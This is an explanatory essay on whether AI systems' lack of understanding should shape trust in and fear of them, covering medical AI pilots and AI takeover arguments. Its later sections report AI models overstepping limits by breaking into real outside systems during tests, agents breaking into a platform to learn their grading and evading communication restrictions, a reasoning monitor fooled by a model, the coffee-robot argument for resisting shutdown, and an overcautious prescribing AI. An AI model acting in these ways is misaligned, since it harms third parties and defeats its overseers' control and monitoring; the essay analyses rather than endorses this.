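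Most of the figures also measure accuracy rather than harm. The asthma rule never decided anyone's treatment. DeGrave told Imaging Technology News, in *Medical AI models rely on shortcuts*, that clinical use of the COVID-19 programs was probably "rare or nonexistent". The 2026 study of Epic's second version was not designed to show whether that version saves lives.

None of these programs was a general model, so the cases are only indirect evidence about the language models that doctors and patients now consult. Some of the faults could also occur in general models. The problem with the mark in the two-hospital example comes from the images and the test, regardless of how many other tasks the model can do. A general model trained further on one hospital's images could learn the same shortcut.

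The asthma error is less likely to carry over unchanged to a general model, which has probably read many times that asthma makes lung infections more dangerous. The pneumonia programs had no way to learn this. A general model might reject the rule if someone asked about it, but it might not use that knowledge when it scores patients, just as GPT-4o explained a rhyme scheme correctly and then broke it. Researchers can look for such errors with the same methods that exposed them in the narrow programs, by giving a general model X-rays with swapped markers, or patient records that stop before the doctor orders the first test.

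## What the claim implies for trust

Critics tend to blame failures like those of the hospital programs on a lack of understanding, and some also advise against relying on AI for most work. *AI Doesn't Know What It's Doing*, an essay in the American religious magazine First Things, argues for example that language models assemble text from word frequencies without grasping the ideas in it, and that people credit AI with a reliability it will never have. The essay says AI suits narrowly defined tasks but not those that require spontaneous decisions in uncertain surroundings, which it takes to include most tasks.

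The essay's examples end in early 2025, and its claim that AI cannot advance human knowledge in any theoretical sense did not survive the proofs of 2026. The inference could still be sound for other kinds of work. It runs roughly like this:

1. The system does not understand its subject.
2. Without understanding, good performance on past cases does not carry over to new ones.
3. Anyone who uses the system will give it new cases, so nobody should rely on it.

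Critics usually argue for the first step at length and leave the second unstated.

### What an explanation is worth

The second step is a good rule for people. A medical student who can explain why aspirin makes bleeding worse will probably think twice before giving it to a patient with an ulcer, even if no lecture mentioned that situation. Examiners depend on this, because people misunderstand medicine in a limited number of ways.

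AI systems can go wrong in other ways. The language models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested often misapplied concepts they had defined correctly, so a model's good exam answer is weaker evidence of how it will handle its next patient than a student's would be. This complicates a popular proposal to hold AI prescribers to standards as rigorous as those for human doctors, who go through years of testing and training. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reports that Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, and other experts support this. Doctors' supervised training would probably transfer to machines better than their written tests.

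But the weak link between explaining and doing also weakens the critics' inference, because a model that explains a method wrongly, or can't explain it at all, may still use it correctly. Claude 3.5 Haiku described a method of addition it had not used, and still got the sum right. Language models also mix general methods with shortcuts, so a model may understand what it is doing on one question and not on the next.

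Performance can also carry over to new cases without understanding. A drug understands nothing about the disease it treats, yet a drug that worked in a trial usually works for new patients because their bodies resemble those of the people in the trial. Doctors are more careful with patients who differ from the volunteers, such as infants or pregnant women. The second step should therefore make a weaker claim, that without understanding, performance carries over only to cases that resemble the tested ones in the ways that matter. That is a reason to find out which cases those are, but not to refuse the system altogether.

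### Trust and reliance

Some philosophers reject trust in AI on other grounds. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that narrow AI is not the kind of thing anyone can trust, however well it performs. The paper responds to a European Commission expert group that had called for "trustworthy AI" and counted the technology itself among the things people should trust.

Someone who trusts another person to do something has confidence in them, thinks them competent, and is vulnerable if they fail. AI can meet these conditions, since a passenger may be confident in a self-driving car, think it competent, and get hurt if it crashes. But in Ryan's view, trust also involves the possibility of betrayal and depends on the other person's motives. One theory requires the trusted person to act from goodwill, moved by the thought that someone is counting on them. Another requires them to be committed to doing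 what they ought to do, and holds that they can properly be blamed if they don't. Ryan holds that AI fails the first requirement because it feels nothing and the second because it cannot bear responsibility. A third theory treats trust as a prediction from past behaviour. AI can satisfy that one, but Ryan says it describes reliance rather than trust.

An example from the philosopher Richard Holton, which Alberto Giubilini retells on an Oxford ethics blog, shows the difference. A climber near the top of a rock can grab either a rope or a companion's hand, and thinks both are equally likely to hold. The climber would have someone to feel betrayed by if the companion didn't bother to pull, but not if the rope gave way.

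Other philosophers think AI can be trustworthy in a full sense. According to *Beyond the algorithm*, Simion and Kelp define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. They argue that an AI system can have obligations because of what its designers meant it to do and what it has a history of doing successfully. Goodwill would add to its trustworthiness but isn't necessary.

A hospital can choose software without settling this dispute. Ryan accepts that people can rely on AI and says that ruling out trust in it is no reason to distrust it. The argument about missing emotions applies equally to a thermometer, so it can't help anyone tell a good program from a bad one. But the argument does matter when deciding who is to blame. If a self-driving car crashes because of a fault in its decisions, Ryan thinks it would be absurd for the manufacturer to argue that the car had acted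 on its own. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* similarly calls trust in AI a metaphor for trust in the people who design or use it.

Knowing someone's motives also helps predict their behaviour. Ryan borrows the case of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. His record may be spotless, but his staff have good reason to expect worse treatment if the law changes. Goodwill, like understanding, is a reason to expect good behaviour in circumstances that nobody has tested. Someone who can only rely on a system lacks that reason, so they need a measured record of its behaviour and a clear idea of where that record stops applying.

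### Grounds for relying on a system

Giubilini quotes Maria Rosaria Taddeo's definition of trust between two programs, which is close to such a rule. One program trusts another if the share of the other's past actions that succeeded is above a threshold. Giubilini doubts that this should be called trust. It is a sensible start as a rule for reliance, but it has to count the right past actions.

The relevant test results are those on the kind of case the system will be used on. Epic's first sepsis model did much worse at Michigan than Epic had reported, so a hospital learns most from a trial on its own patients, using only the information doctors would have when they needed the prediction. The trial also has to be large if errors are rare. If a program makes a serious error in 1% of cases, the chance that a trial of 100 cases contains none is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. As a rule of thumb, n cases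 without an error rule out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above 3/n, which is 3% for 100 cases and 0.6% for 500.

A system is also easier to rely on if it shows which of its answers are doubtful. It is well calibrated if about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right, and likewise at other levels. A clinic could then accept the most confident answers and send the rest to a doctor. Calibration doesn't require understanding, because developers can adjust the system's stated confidence to match its past results. But calibration can fail along with the rest of the system's performance when new cases differ from past ones, as happened with the COVID-19 network misled by a swapped X-ray marker.

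The safest outputs are those that people can check without relying on the system. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Formal proofs are the clearest large-scale example. A checking program confirms that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so the proof is valid whether or not its author understood the theorem. A person still has to make sure that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

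A program can confirm that a cream is on an approved list, but no program can prove that the cream is right for someone's skin.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

When outputs are hard to check, an organisation can rely on a system a little at first and more as its record grows. Utah is trying this with acne prescriptions. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health announced that the state had authorised its AI to issue initial prescriptions, a task that had belonged to licensed professionals. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

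1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out.
2. The AI issues prescriptions by itself in a stage covering 500 patients, and a physician reviews its decisions afterwards.
3. A physician checks a sample of its prescriptions every week.

ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which draws on a post by the company, gives somewhat different details. Two physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, and the later sample is 10% a month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the system passes to a physician. To move to the next stage, the system needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state.

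The pilot also limits the harm an error can do. The AI treats only adults without severe acne and can choose only from preapproved topical treatments.

The safety targets are less demanding than they sound. Even if the true rate of serious adverse events were 1%, a hundred patients could easily go without one by luck. The final sample could miss errors too. If ten of 1,000 prescriptions are wrong, a random 10% sample has about a 35% chance of including none of the wrong ones. These odds may be acceptable for acne creams, but they would be much harder to accept for blood thinners.

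Agreement with physicians is also an imperfect measure of being right, as an earlier pilot in Utah illustrates. Since January, residents have been able to renew about 190 medicines through an AI service called Doctronic. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's own physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

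The company has publicised a higher figure, 97%, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two physicians accepted it. The second physician looked only at cases where the first had asked for more information, so the second review could raise the figure but not lower it. Some of the disagreement may reflect differences between doctors, however. According to State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

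The system seems to err on the side of caution, which is usually safer in prescribing. Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) explains that the AI must pass a case to a physician if the information conflicts. Physicians thought 31% of the referrals it made for clinical reasons were overcautious. This caution also means the service handles fewer requests. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 refill requests from January to September. Its record on the renewals it recommends is weak evidence of how it would do on the other requests.

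The medical licensing board learned of the refill pilot from the news, and 11 of its members asked the state to halt it, citing side effects and drug interactions. After about three months, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers had found potential weaknesses when users deliberately tried to mislead the system. Trials on ordinary patients would probably not have exposed these weaknesses, so the state gets a different kind of evidence by asking for a demonstration version to attack, a practice described in the office's *Regulatory Relief Process*.

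### When a human check is worth its price

How long people should keep checking a system depends on what its errors cost. Suppose a program makes an error in 2% of cases and each error costs $5,000. The expected loss is 0.02 × $5,000 = $100 per case, so a $40 check that catches the errors saves a net $60. If the error rate falls to 0.5%, the expected loss is $25, and the check costs more than it saves. The check breaks even at an error rate of 40/5,000, or 0.8%.

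Real reviewers miss some errors. If p is the error rate, L the loss per error and c the share of errors that the check catches, the check is worth making only if

c × p × L > cost of the check

At an error rate of 2%, the $40 check therefore costs more than it saves if the reviewer catches fewer than 40% of the errors.

The sum doesn't depend on whether the program understands anything. It does depend on p being the error rate for future cases, which nobody can measure in advance. Suppose a firm measured 0.5% and stopped checking. Then a new group of customers arrives and makes up 10% of all cases, and the program gets 10% of theirs wrong. The overall error rate rises to 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.45%. These are the average costs of three policies, assuming a perfect check:

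| Policy | Cost per case |
|---|---|
| Check nothing | $72.50 |
| Check every case | $40.00 |
| Check only the new group | $26.50 |

The best policy requires the firm to recognise the new group, and a firm that has stopped checking may not know that anything has changed. Checking one case in 20 at random would cost only $2 a case, but it would be slow to reveal the change. In 1,000 cases, it would find an average of 0.7 errors, compared with 0.25 before the change, a difference too small to notice.

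Staged oversight has the same weakness, because physicians check the smallest share of cases when the service is open to the most patients. The first 100 people to try an acne app may also differ from those who come later. Utah's slides list ideas for long-term rules, including monitoring for such drift and a "digital residency", which would presumably resemble the supervised practice of new doctors.

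When a firm has no error rates for the new cases, evidence about understanding can help it judge whether they will be high or low. If researchers have altered the program's internal activity and found that it uses the right causes, the error rate will probably rise less than if it relies on a shortcut. The critics' second step therefore matters most for rare or unprecedented cases, such as patients in the first weeks of a new disease, and much less when the system has a long, recent record on cases of the same kind.

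### What leads people to trust AI

Most people who decide whether to use an AI system have neither kind of evidence. In *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?*, Inie (2024) studied the reasons they give instead. In late 2023, more than 450 people from over 30 countries read short descriptions of pairs of invented products, such as a driverless lorry and a driverless overnight bus. For each pair, they said which product they would be more likely to trust for their own use and which they thought would give its users better results, and they could explain why.

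Inie identified four lines of reasoning in nearly 3,000 written answers and named them "human favoritism", "black box", "OPSEC" (a military abbreviation for operational security) and "wicked world, tame computers". One respondent disliked a product's data collection but expected the data to make it more accurate. So a person can expect good answers from a system and still have reservations about using it.

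The survey is a limited guide to behaviour. The products did not exist, so nobody could check their track records, and Inie analysed the reasons people gave, not how often they chose each product. Each participant saw one of several descriptions of a product, some technical and some closer to excited news coverage, and the wording influenced some evaluations. Inie also cites an experiment by Mehrotra and colleagues with a program that estimates calories, in which fairness about bias had the strongest influence on trust scores.

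The survey was not designed to test whether people rely more on a system when they believe it understands. To test that, researchers could give two groups the same program with the same record, tell only one group that the program understands its subject, and compare how often each group follows its advice. An effect seems likely, since people are used to judging competence by explanations. Someone who judges programs this way, as an examiner judges a medical student, may rely too much on a chatbot that explains things well and too little on a program that has an excellent record but explains nothing.

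## What the claim implies for fear

The claim that AI systems are narrow or lack understanding reassures some writers, because a program that does only one job or has no grasp of the world seems unlikely to take over. Others reply that a machine can do great harm without understanding anything. Still others think the lack of understanding is itself the danger, because people will rely on the machines anyway.

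### The case for not worrying

In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also design better machines than people can. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Luciano Floridi, who later described AI as agency without intelligence, answered the fear of such machines in the 2016 essay *Should we be afraid of AI?*. He called true AI, the kind in science-fiction films, "utterly implausible". To show the field's real state, he cited Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft removed from Twitter after 16 hours because it had begun to praise Hitler. Floridi wrote that Tay was no better than kitchen paper, absorbing the nasty messages people sent it.

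Floridi's argument relied on machines' lack of understanding. He accepted that machines were outperforming people at more and more tasks, but held that no conscious, intelligent being would emerge from a device that only computes.

In *Worried about AI taking over the world?*, the neuroscientist Eleni Vasilaki (2018) argues mainly from AI's narrowness. Google DeepMind's Go program invented moves no human had played, but it could do nothing else. A toddler can learn by watching someone solve a problem once, whereas AI needed huge amounts of data and had trouble with tasks very unlike those it trained on. Vasilaki adds that no AI has the understanding of the world that people build up over years. RTÉ's *Why AI will not outsmart us*, an opinion piece from the same year, ties AI's narrowness more closely to its lack of understanding. It argues that people reason from causes and AI only from associations,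 so AI will succeed at limited tasks, whereas taking over the world "would be a general task".

Erik Larson's book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives a reason to expect AI to stay narrow. Larson argues that AI works by induction, generalising from many examples, while everyday thinking depends on abduction, guessing at an explanation. For example, someone who sees a wet street might suppose that it has rained, then drop the idea on noticing a burst pipe. Larson holds that nobody knows how to program abduction, so success at narrow tasks brings general intelligence no closer. On this account, AI systems are narrow because they lack understanding.

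The premise that AI systems are narrow has held up worst. In 2021 Melanie Mitchell said that AI systems could not transfer their brilliance to any other domain. Her example was an Atari-playing program that had to relearn the game if someone moved the paddle a few pixels. When Quanta Magazine asked in 2026 whether this was still true, Mitchell answered that language models are "trained on everything", so in a sense they don't have to transfer anything. Vasilaki's point about toddlers has held up better, since models still need far more data than a child does. But the fear is about what a system can do once it is trained, however much data that took.

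Larson's argument is harder to judge. The well-aimed search that led to the Jacobian counterexample resembles abduction, but a defender of Larson can answer that there is nothing like a proof checker for testing a guess about why a street is wet.

### Harm without comprehension

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) define the danger by what a system's objective is and how well the system chooses actions to achieve it, whether or not it is conscious. Bostrom argues that a highly capable system could have almost any final goal, and that very different goals would lead to some of the same intermediate ones, such as gaining resources and staying switched on. In Russell's example, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, even if it doesn't fear death, because it can't fetch coffee when it is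 off.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of ability "competence without comprehension". Natural selection produced wings without understanding flight, and a computer can add without knowing what a number is.

This is a good answer to Floridi, whose argument allows that unconscious machines might outperform people at nearly everything. It is a weaker answer to Vasilaki. A chess engine is very competent and has an objective, but it can't stop anyone from unplugging it, because it can only consider chess moves. If AI systems were that narrow, people would be safe from a takeover, though not from accidents.

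The reply also leaves out harm that depends on what people believe a system can do. Bender's list of products called AI includes programs that supposedly tell from a photograph of someone's face whether they are a criminal. Such a program could put innocent people in prison even if it were useless, as long as the police believed its results.

### Planning against resistance

Bostrom's worst scenarios involve a system that pursues a plan for a long time while people try to stop it, which is much harder than doing damage once. The people would change passwords, disconnect machines and invent countermeasures that are in no training data, so the system would face a distribution shift that its opponents created on purpose.

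The theorems of Richens and colleagues suggest that such a system would need something like a world model, including knowledge of causes, but a real system need not meet the theorems' idealised standards to be dangerous. KataGo's defeats show that a very competent planner can lose to an opponent who finds a gap in its understanding.

Bacteria seem to be a counterexample. They defeat antibiotics against the determined resistance of the drug industry, and they have no model of anything. They succeed because there are so many of them and because failures cost the survivors nothing. Suppose one blind attempt at something works with probability p = 0.0001. With 10,000 attempts, the chance that at least one works is

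1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Now suppose that each failed attempt has a chance q of alerting defenders who then shut the whole effort down. The chance of succeeding before that happens is

p / (p + (1 − p)q)

For q = 0.01, this is only about 1%. A planner that could predict what the defenders would do, and so had a 0.1 probability of success on each attempt, would succeed about 92% of the time overall. Blind trial and error can therefore beat resistance when failures go unnoticed, but a model of the situation matters a great deal when defenders notice them.

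So the critics have a better argument here than their opponents usually admit. A system can do harm without understanding anything, but it probably needs understanding, in the internal-structure sense, to sustain a takeover against alert opponents. Showing that AI systems lack such understanding would be a real reason not to fear that scenario, but they don't lack it altogether. Mitchell agrees that dealing with novelty takes a world model, or a collection of them. In a March interview with Benjamin Riley (2026), *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, she doubted that language models had that capacity yet. By September GPT-6 Astra had mastered the games of ARC-AGI-3, although those games have no opponent who changes the rules in response to the player.

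### When people rely on the machines too much

Dennett worried less about machines seizing control than about people overestimating how much their new tools understand and giving them authority beyond their competence. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the chatbot ELIZA, had much the same fear in the 1970s. Mitchell told Riley that Weizenbaum's worries "are all still live today", and complained that people describe AI systems as devious and scheming and that politicians make policy on that basis.

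Test scores can also cause misplaced trust. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine about an AI system that was very good at answering questions about diagrams in scientific papers. In a control experiment, it could still do the task without seeing the diagrams, because the wording of the questions was associated with the right answers. A laboratory that trusted the score and used the system to read its own diagrams would have relied on an ability the system did not have.

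Bender blames the sellers more than the users. In *The AI Con* (2025), which Voices of VR quotes, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna write that companies apply the label "AI" when they profit from persuading others that a technology can do things that "intrinsically require human judgment, perception, or creativity". On this view, the lack of understanding that reassures Floridi makes the products harmful. Floridi and Vasilaki also worry about people, so they disagree with Bender less than it seems. Vasilaki imagines a program that learns from past engineering students, most of them men, and judges applicants by what it learned. She concludes that human greed and "human unintelligence" are much scarier than the artificial kind.

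The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also focus on people and institutions but put less emphasis on understanding. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without resembling a separate species. They name Bostrom's work as an example of the view they oppose. They have since revised parts of their position. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also "underplayed the importance of jaggedness", meaning the unevenness of AI's abilities, and so underestimated how fast AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity.

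That second admission matters to the whole argument about narrowness, because an average over many abilities can look reassuring even when one dangerous ability is far above it. A system that can't edit a video may still be very good at breaking into computers.

### The break-ins of 2026

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models entered real outside systems without permission. All four happened in cybersecurity tests that one partner company built. In each test, the model's task was to retrieve a secret from another machine in a fictional scenario. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but they did because of a misconfiguration. No prompt specified which systems were off limits.

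Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covered the first three and judged them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which seemed to believe that everything they found was part of the exercise. In September, after a closer study, Anthropic changed its assessment. It now found two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which they interpreted evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. The other was recklessness, a readiness to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm. The three models behaved differently:

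- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public library, and 15 real systems installed it. Early on, it wrote that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then argued itself back to the view that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems it met gave the year as 2026.
- Claude Opus 4.7 wrote, correctly, that its target was a real company. The company shared a name with the fictional target, so the model assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise.
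- An unreleased research model checked whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a replica of the whole thing. It later realised its mistake and stopped. When Anthropic reran the test from earlier points, the model usually continued the attack.

The fourth incident, from January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has studied less.

Several writers consider such incidents no reason to fear powerful AI. Higdon (2026), in *The Danger Isn’t That AI Is Too Smart — It’s That It’s Stupid*, argues that AI isn't intelligent enough to follow basic instructions. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames faults in the test environments that years-old security standards would have prevented, and denies that the models outsmarted the people overseeing them. Some of Anthropic's findings support these views. The models used basic methods, worked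 alone, and never tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic found no sign of any goal beyond the assigned task.

But Higdon's explanation doesn't fit these four cases well. Nobody had told the models to stay away from the systems they attacked, and they spent 10 to 34 hours per run pursuing the instruction they did have. The explanation may fit OpenAI's agents better. Kapoor and Narayanan report that hundreds of those agents got onto the internet and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded on a test, and that agents under evaluation used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions on communicating.

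Someone who agrees with Russell and Bostrom would say that the incidents confirm the central point. Mythos 5 was mistaken about where it was, or at least wrote as if it were mistaken, and this did not protect the people whose systems it entered. Skill and single-minded pursuit of an ordinary goal were enough for it to get in. But the incidents provide little evidence about planning against resistance, because it met hardly any. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by July had not noticed the intrusions.

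Kapoor and Narayanan see the incidents mainly as a security problem. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they think known methods of control would have stopped the OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, though they don't think the problem of controlling more capable agents is solved. They are also somewhat reassured that the behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done.

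The investigation also involved misplaced reliance. In July Anthropic inferred what the models believed from what they had written, and in September it said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. It also tested an automated monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of reckless behaviour. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the surroundings were simulated. Mitchell's warning about trusting fluent systems apparently also applies to programs that supervise other programs.

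A lack of understanding explains only part of what went wrong. Opus 4.7 had identified its target correctly and attacked it anyway. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so it could use the relevant information but had not looked for it. Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same computer outputs without the preceding record, and these copies were much more likely to conclude that the outputs came from real systems. The model could therefore read the evidence, but this ability didn't control what it did during the test. Somewhat clearer evidence that the systems were real barely changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

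A model that recognises real systems more reliably should cause fewer accidents of this kind, provided it also acts on what it recognises. But the same improvement would make a model with a harmful goal more dangerous.

It is unclear how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models at work and found nothing else as severe. But only 9.2 million records showed enough sign of internet access to need a closer look, so in most of the others the model probably had no opportunity to act this way. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that the test was simulated. Anthropic was also judging its own products, though it has given METR wide access for an independent investigation.

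### How long narrowness might last

Even if AI's narrowness protects people today, that protection is only as reliable as the forecast that AI will stay narrow. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes revising such a forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

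The results in mathematics were a major reason. Patel concedes that the progress has been mostly in work that a checker can verify, and quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields. But Patel thinks this matters less for AI research than for mathematics. A long list of settled conjectures has limited value to mathematicians, who mainly want to understand. AI companies are mainly looking for recipes that measurably make training more efficient, and will use them even if nobody can explain why they work.

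In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that GPT-6 "is also narrow intelligence", since it can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit Patel's videos. "Uneven" would be a better word than "narrow", but the complaint about video editing is fair. Patel argues that narrow skill in AI research would be enough to produce more general systems, because better learning methods tend to work everywhere. For example, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, began as a way to improve translation.

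If this claim is right, narrowness is much less comforting. The best objection came from a listener, Cindy Wu, who said that someone first has to define a measure of progress that a system can't game, and that this is most of the work. Patel answers with several candidates, including how well a model predicts text it hasn't trained on and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. Scores on unfamiliar games have risen sharply in ARC-AGI-3, yet the best models still fell short on Epoch AI's office work. A measure can evidently improve greatly before the general ability it stands for does.

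The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation published on 27 November (Patel, 2026), he gave 2040 as his median estimate for full automation. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other guest, put it above 50%.

Erdil's main reason is doubt that AI could improve itself fast enough, on a fixed supply of computing power and real-world data, to fit ten years of progress into six months. The main reason isn't narrowness or a lack of understanding, and Erdil expects AI to become considerably broader very soon. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 it will beat any game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. In April 2025, when Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu talked to Patel, general AI was still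 expected to be three decades away.

Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that their probabilities are not very far apart, and that the world needs a plan whichever is right. Erdil, the more sceptical of the two, thinks it is too early for a pause.
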